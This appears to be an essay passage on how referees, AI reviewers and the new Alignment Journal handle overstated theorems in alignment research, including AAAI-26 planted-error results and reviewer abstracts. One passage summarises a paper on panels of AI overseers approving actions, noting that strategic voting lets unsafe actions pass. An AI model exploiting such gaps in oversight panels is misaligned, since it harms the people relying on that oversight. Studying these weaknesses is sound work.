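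Referees rarely read line by line. They look for the step where the difficulty must lie, often because they have tried the problem themselves, and they examine anything that seems too good to be true. They skip steps they believe they could fill in. One interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully but said, "I simply believed the second part because it was very plausible." Referees also trust authors with a good record more than they trust recent graduates. In an earlier survey of 13 editors by Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), only about half expected referees to check every detail.

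According to the interviewees, referees seldom find an error that destroys a result. More often they find a gap, where they can't see how one line leads to the next. A famous example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Nick Katz, one of the referees, emailed Wiles a stream of questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one revealed a serious flaw that Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof.

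Most other errors are found when somebody, often the author, tries to use a result. One mathematician found a mistake while correcting the final page proofs of a paper that a leading journal had accepted. Editors know that published papers contain errors, but they still trust them more than unrefereed papers. One editor said that refereeing "adds a bit of certainty".

In *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, Greiffenhagen describes how editors at leading journals first ask senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on whether a result matters, and send the paper for a full check only if that opinion is favourable. An overstated abstract could help its author most at this stage, before anyone has compared it closely with the theorem.

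Mathematical referees catch some missing assumptions. *The Psychology of Peer Review* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2025) describes a Dr. Smith who submits a theorem whose formal statement leaves out a condition that the proof uses. The referee constructs a counterexample and the journal rejects the paper, although one sentence would have fixed the error. The post describes this situation as common and recommends that referees be more charitable.

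A referee can reasonably be charitable about a slip that the author can fix before publication. But a charitable expert can also miss an overstatement in a title by supplying the missing condition from memory. Readers from outside the field can't supply it, so the title misleads them. To protect them, a referee has to read the title more literally than a specialist normally would.

### What carries over to alignment theorems

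The *BMJ* percentages don't apply to theorems, because a reader of a theorem has the whole argument on the page, while a medical referee can't watch the trial. The planted errors were also mostly faults of method rather than overstatements. The abstracts in the BioMed Central study are a better guide, and they suggest that referees can improve the body of a paper without changing its most prominent claim. Similarly, the power-seeking paper kept its unconditional title at NeurIPS.

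Plausibility is a less useful guide in alignment theory than in older branches of mathematics. A number theorist can often tell that a method is too weak to prove what an author claims, because many people have tried it on similar problems. Alignment theorists have far fewer earlier results to draw on, and their definitions are often new. The resampling theorem about natural latents seemed so plausible that four people who saw numerical evidence against it first assumed the fault was in the computation.

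In AI alignment, as in mathematics, people who use a result generally find its errors, unless they rely only on a verbal summary. Gillen and Harwood wanted a better version of the resampling proof, which led them to discover that it failed. A mathematician who builds on a theorem needs its exact statement, and will usually discover a missing assumption when the next proof fails. But many people who cite a theorem about AI use only its summary, as one step in an argument about risk or policy, and their argument doesn't visibly fail if the summary is too strong. This may be why people cited the good regulator theorem for decades while hardly anyone examined what it proved.

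Disputes over what a theorem shows also occur outside alignment. Greiffenhagen mentions Rosental's research on how logicians received a theorem about fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. They argued more about what the theorem demonstrated than about whether it was correct.

### AI reviewers

In 2025 the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. Each paper also had at least two human referees in the first round. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 model. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. In the correctness stage it could run code to test the mathematics. Generating all the reviews took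 less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and dwelt more on minor issues. The most common complaint in the written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

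Of the committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns that a human would have had difficulty finding, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and an author who praises a review for finding an error may not have checked that the error was real.

The researchers therefore ran their own test, in which a language model inserted 783 errors into 120 papers from the previous year's conference, about a third of them from game theory and economics. They compared the full system with a single prompt for the same task.

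| Type of planted error | Found with one prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

Overstatement fits best under "story", which covers what a paper claims to contribute and whether the evidence supports it. The full system, which had a stage for this, found nearly twice as many such errors as the single prompt. For correctness, the improvement was only 15 percentage points. This suggests that a model can miss an overstatement partly because nobody asked it to look for one. The same may be true of human referees.

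The result needs some caution, partly because a separate run of a language model decided whether each review had caught the error, although people who checked 40 of these decisions agreed with all but one. Two people inspected 35 of the planted errors and agreed that 22 deserved a mention in a review. They accepted five of the six story errors but only three of the seven significance errors. The test didn't count false alarms, so a review with a long list of complaints could score well. Human referees didn't take the test, so the 76% for correctness can't be compared with the 29% at the *BMJ*.

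The significance stage found 53% of the errors it was meant to catch, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45% of them. The system dropped some correct objections when it combined its findings. An editor who wanted to catch overstated titles could keep a separate answer on whether a title overstates the findings, instead of relying on a general report.

AI can also help human referees write better reports. The developers of the Alignment journal, who plan to show referees an AI report only after the referees submit their own, describe a 2025 experiment at ICLR, another machine learning conference. A model read more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested changes, for instance where a comment was vague. About 27% of the referees who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Such suggestions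 could make complaints about overstatement harder to ignore, for instance by leading a referee to replace "the claims are too strong" with "the title omits the condition that the report can't affect the event", which tells the author what to change.

### What a proof checker certifies

If the proof-checking language Lean accepts a proof, it almost certainly proves the formal statement. Referees who spend most of their eight to ten hours looking for gaps could then spend that time on other questions.

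But the author still has to choose the statement, and may choose the wrong one. Suppose someone formalises the toy theorem about honest forecasts using whole percentages. A report r runs from 0 to 100, and x is 100 if the server fails and 0 otherwise. For natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 70 − 100 equals 0. The penalty (r − x)² is therefore zero whenever the server fails, whatever the forecast was. The best report is then 0 unless failure is certain, and Lean will accept a proof of this.

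An author trying to prove that honesty is best would soon notice the problem, because the proof would fail. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous, since they can be used to prove anything. If the author accidentally assumed that a report was both above and below 50, Lean would accept a proof that the forecaster is honest and also a proof that the forecaster is dishonest. A good safeguard is to prove in Lean that at least one forecaster satisfies all the assumptions.

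Lorell's August 2026 proof about natural latents seems to have avoided these mistakes, since it matched another reader's formal version of the conjecture. Lean certifies a relationship between two kinds of latent, but not that these latents are the concepts people and AI systems actually use.

The 2023 auditors' point about unreadable codes applies here too, because a natural latent scrambled with a reversible code is still a natural latent with the same errors. Someone still has to decide whether "natural" fairly describes what the theorem is about.

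### Testing for overstated theorems

No one in these experiments was asked to compare a theorem with its title. The AAAI benchmark comes closest, but its story errors cover much more than theorems, and the *BMJ* referees reviewed clinical studies.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect a hundred correct theorems with accurate titles, remove one necessary condition from half of the titles, and then ask human referees and AI models which titles claim too much and which condition is missing. Without the unchanged titles, a referee who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The researchers should also avoid well-known cases such as the power-seeking theorem, since a model may have been trained on the forum's corrections. Running the test twice, once with a general request for a review and once with a direct question about the title, would show how many overstatements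 referees and models miss only because they weren't asked about the title.

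## The Alignment Journal and its reviewer-written abstracts

The Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026, plans to ask reviewers about a paper's caveats and to print the answer. One reviewer of each accepted paper will write a *reviewer abstract*, a short public guide printed beside the authors' abstract. People who read only the abstracts could still learn about a condition that the authors left out.

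### Two conferences and a journal

The journal grew out of ILIAD, a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment. About 120 people attended the first, in Berkeley, California, in 2024. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the conference organisers called the wait of more than eight months for nine papers "silly" and admitted that holding the papers to a consistent standard had been hard.

The organisers of the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, aimed to finish reviewing within two months. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. Papers had 2.5 reviews on average, at about $300 each, so a paper cost about $850 including the abstract. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. It is hard to tell from this whether payment works, because the conference also gave reviewers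 a deadline. By April 2026 the organisers had not yet sent the money or asked the reviewers what they thought of it.

The organisers announced the Alignment Journal in March 2026 and later began inviting selected authors to submit. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on October 22 that anyone could submit, in the month the organisers had planned. The journal's home page that day showed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. The page now calls the reviewer abstract a "review summary".

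Some of the people from earlier disputes now have formal roles at the journal. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped correct the power-seeking post in 2019, is one of the eight senior editors who make the scholarly decisions. The advisory board includes Paul Christiano, who found the weakness in Cohen's bound, and Marcus Hutter, one of Cohen's co-authors. Advisers don't normally handle papers.

### Pay, self-nomination and confidentiality

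Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, in *An Alignment Journal*, described the design in April 2026. They expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review and about $3,000 a paper, to get reviewers to read closely and report quickly. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the reviewing would add a few per cent. Their sample schedule is

pay = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the reviewer abstract,

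where q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. The deadline is four weeks, and appendices don't count as pages. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, earns $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early earns $1,500 if the reviewer also writes the abstract. At the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's mathematicians reported, $600 comes to $60 to $75 an hour.

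The base rate for a review doesn't count appendix pages, which suits theorems poorly because authors often put their proofs in an appendix. A ten-page paper with thirty more pages of proofs in the appendix has a base rate of $300, the same as a ten-page essay. Riedel and colleagues mention long appendices as a case that may need its own guidelines. The bonus for early reports could also discourage slow checking. Gillen and Harwood needed several days just to confirm the flaw in the resampling proof. A reviewer who stopped at finding the proof plausible could have reported a week sooner and earned another $100. The double rate for excellent reviews encourages careful checking, if the editor can tell which reviews are excellent.

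Riedel and colleagues also say that payment could make people less willing to review as a favour, lead editors to reward their friends, and make reviewers suspect that praise pays better than criticism. They mention letting authors help judge the quality of reviews, but a reviewer who objected to a title would then depend for money partly on the person who wrote it. The organisers of ODYSSEY promised to pay for positive and negative reviews alike, which seems a better rule if editors alone decide what counts as excellent. They treat the scheme as an experiment and say they will change or scrap it if it backfires. Reviewers whose employers or visas forbid payment could send the money to a charity.

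The journal publicly lists each paper once an editor decides to send it out for review, so anyone can volunteer to review it. The editor judges volunteers on their expertise, like any other candidate. Riedel and colleagues think interest in a paper strongly motivates useful reviews and is a major advantage of forums. The case of the resampling theorem supports this view, since the two people who broke it had chosen to study it. Volunteers may have a personal agenda, but probably less often than author-suggested reviewers, whom many journals already use.

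Reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous to them during review, and the discussion between them is private. Riedel and colleagues expect people to be more honest and less defensive in private, and want to protect junior reviewers from reprisals. After acceptance, the journal names the reviewers by default, which gives them credit for careful work. Because the discussion stays private, readers can't follow the argument behind a caveat. Anyone could read Christiano's example against Cohen's bound and Cohen's answer to it on the forum, while a reader of the journal would get perhaps a sentence about the same exchange.

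The Alignment journal plans to let reviewers use any AI tool, but they would have to disclose it by ticking a box and would be responsible for any errors they pass on. The journal also intends to buy a report from a specialised AI service, at about $30 to $50 a paper. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that they don't all anchor on the same one. Before that stage, another AI tool would show the editor problems that an expert can confirm from a paragraph or two of the paper. A title that omits a theorem's condition should often be such a problem, because the editor only has to compare the title with the theorem.

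On the day the journal opened, King and Worthington (2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct. If this is also true of theorems, the journal may get more for its money by paying people to judge which caveats matter and sign their names to that judgment than by paying them to search for errors.

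### The rule on caveats

The Alignment Journal's acceptance criteria cover verbal summaries as well as proofs. Proofs must be correct, and authors must present caveats "with prominence appropriate to their seriousness (e.g., in the abstract)".

Under this rule, Conant and Ashby would have had to concede in the abstract, rather than later in the paper, that some optimal regulators are not models, which contradicts their title. The power-seeking paper is a harder case because its abstract includes the condition that its title leaves out. The rule doesn't cover titles, and editors still have to decide how serious a missing condition is.

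"Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents", one of the papers under review in October, is an example of what editors will face. It is about a panel of AI overseers that approve or reject actions on a person's behalf, though none of them has to share the person's goals. Suppose there are two overseers, and an action brings a benefit of a to one and b to the other, compared with some safe default. The person's benefit is a + b. If both overseers must approve, an action passes only if neither a nor b is negative, so the person can't lose. But if the panel tolerates one disapproval, an action with a = 1 and b = −5 goes through, and the person loses 4.

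The paper's theorem gives the exact condition for tolerating k disapprovals. Whichever k overseers we remove, the person's utility must equal a sum of nonnegative multiples of the remaining overseers' utilities, plus a term that is never negative for any feasible action. The example fails this condition because, without the second overseer, no multiple of a can offset b when it is −5.

The authors' abstract includes a serious caveat, in line with the rule. If overseers vote strategically, a panel that tolerates disapprovals can approve unsafe actions even when every overseer is aligned.

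Another of the four extends Richens and colleagues' world-model theorem to agents that act partly at random. Its authors conclude in the abstract that such agents "cannot avoid learning their environment through the usage of randomization". But an agent that picks every action by rolling a die need not learn anything about its environment. This is a small slip, because the abstract explains a few sentences earlier that the theorem covers only agents that are nearly optimal at a wide range of goals. A reviewer could fix it by asking the authors to add "near-optimal" to the sentence.

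The journal's organisers also want more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Someone who shows that a proof fails could therefore publish the finding in a refereed journal, whereas Gillen and Harwood first reported their counterexample in a forum comment.

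A refutation still has to meet the journal's general criteria. It must advance the understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could currently read. With few exceptions, it must also already be on a preprint server. The counterexample to the resampling theorem could probably qualify, since much of the theory of natural latents was meant to rest on that theorem. A two-page note pointing out that a paper's title omits a condition probably couldn't, so most overstatements have to be corrected in the reviewer abstracts and on the forums.

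### Two abstracts for one paper

The organisers published three reviewer abstracts from ODYSSEY as examples. One is for "Communication & Trust", Abram Demski's paper on updateless decision theory (UDT), the policy-choosing theory he had recommended to MacAskill. Daniel Alexander Herrmann reviewed the paper and signed the reviewer abstract.

Demski wanted to know whether an agent that follows UDT would ever prefer to rewrite itself. Suppose a robot expects somebody to copy it tonight. The two copies won't be able to communicate, and they earn a reward only if they both press the same one of two buttons. The robot might want to rewrite its program this morning so that it always presses the left button. But if it can leave both copies a note to press left, and trusts them to follow it, it gains nothing by rewriting the program. This trust can also be self-fulfilling, because a copy that expects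 the other to press left does best by pressing left too.

In his own abstract, Demski calls this sort of communication a "release valve" for pressures that could otherwise lead to self-modification. He writes that earlier proofs about UDT were unsatisfying because they relied on strong assumptions, and that his paper makes a new attempt. According to Herrmann, the new theorems also "rely on strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny", though a reader of Demski's abstract could easily conclude otherwise.

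| | Demski's abstract | What Herrmann adds |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | a new attempt to show that UDT would choose itself | in certain fair problems, UDT never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if it trusts itself to follow its own advice; under further conditions, that trust is justified |
| Fairness | not mentioned | the paper defines a fair decision problem, perhaps its more important contribution |
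| Assumptions | earlier proofs needed strong ones | so do these; for example, copies of the agent must recognise one another and coordinate |
| Scope | not mentioned | the framework suits updateless and functional theories better than theories that update on what the agent sees |
| Readers | not mentioned | the formalism is dense and the proofs may seem anticlimactic, but the paper rewards people interested in UDT or in how to compare decision theories |

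The entries on fairness and scope bear on an older dispute, in which Schwarz complained that nobody had defined a fair problem independently of functional decision theory. Demski now offers a definition, but his formalism doesn't distinguish two copies that see different things from a single agent that might see either. That suits a theory in which the agent chooses one policy in advance to cover every observation, but it is awkward for a theory in which the agent first updates on what it sees. Schwarz's objection therefore still has some force. Someone who read only Demski's abstract wouldn't know that the paper discusses fairness.

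Herrmann points out that Demski acknowledges this limit in the body of the paper. Herrmann repeats the caveat where more people will read it, which is most of what correcting an overstatement requires. This took about 500 words, roughly five times the length of Demski's abstract. The organisers ask reviewers to describe a weakness explicitly instead of just calling something weak. Herrmann mostly does this, but spells out only a few of the strong assumptions.

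In "A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence", Aryeh Brill writes that general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, explains in his abstract that nothing in Brill's model learns. It only describes the best way to divide a fixed capacity between general and specialised circuits, so the jump appears when we compare systems of different sizes. Without this explanation, many readers would picture a single system suddenly becoming more general as it trains.

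A reviewer abstract can also introduce an overstatement. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson studied very wide neural networks with random weights. They report in their abstract that a network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when its activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve. The anonymous reviewer left out "nonlinear" and wrote that this happens "whenever" the average is zero. But a function that passes its input through unchanged also averages zero, and it makes the whole network linear, so similar inputs always give similar outputs.

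The reviewer probably took it for granted that activation functions are nonlinear, as a specialist would. The authors had to accept the wording before publication, and apparently they didn't notice the missing word either. The two abstracts appear together, so a reader can at least find the word in the authors' version.

### Withdrawals, rejections and public comments

Authors don't have to endorse a reviewer abstract, but they can block it by withdrawing the paper. Suppose a reviewer writes that a paper's title omits the condition its theorem depends on. An author who can't get that sentence changed can publish elsewhere under the same title, and the objection stays private. Reviewers who know this may soften their wording.

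Riedel and colleagues answer that an editor would try hard to find wording that both sides could accept, and would bring in other editors if necessary. They had worried about such conflicts at ODYSSEY, but very few arose. This is mildly reassuring, although some reviewers may have avoided criticism that would cause trouble, which Herrmann, at least, did not. An author who withdraws at that stage to keep a title also loses an accepted publication, which is a lot to give up.

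The Alignment Journal also considered having editors write the abstracts. An editor might be more neutral, while a reviewer may just repeat the original report. But the journal doesn't pay its editors, and they don't study a paper as closely as its reviewers do.

Rejected papers are a bigger gap, because they get no reviewer abstract. Nearly every submission is already on a preprint server, so a paper that reviewers reject for an overstated theorem stays online with its original title and no warning. The authors may publish the review discussion, but they have little reason to unless they think it was unfair. Reviewers may also rework their own comments and post them publicly, but probably few will, because the sample schedule includes no pay for this and posting could reveal who they are.

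An attentive reader might notice that a paper has disappeared from the list of those under review, but couldn't tell whether the reviewers rejected it or the authors withdrew it. Riedel and colleagues don't plan to draw attention to such papers. They acknowledge that even this much exposure may put off authors from fields where reviewing is secret, though most of the feedback they have received on it was positive.

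The organisers decided not to host public comments on the ILIAD proceedings because they had nobody to moderate them. They suggested that authors post links to their papers on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong. One reader asked for each paper to link to its public discussion as well. The organisers replied that they might let authors add a link, but that they didn't want to decide which discussions were worth reading. Authors would then choose whether to link to a thread that refutes the claim in their paper's title, and they have the most reason to leave it out.

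Problems found after publication may be the hardest to handle. In 2025 the organisers were considering letting authors update their papers at any time, with the reviewed version still available, and letting editors order a new review if someone found a mistake. The journal now describes a published article as the permanent and unchanging form of the work. Under that policy, Turner could not have put his 2023 warning at the top of a paper published in 2021. If the journal adopts new reviews of old papers, a second reviewer abstract could carry such a warning without any change to the paper.
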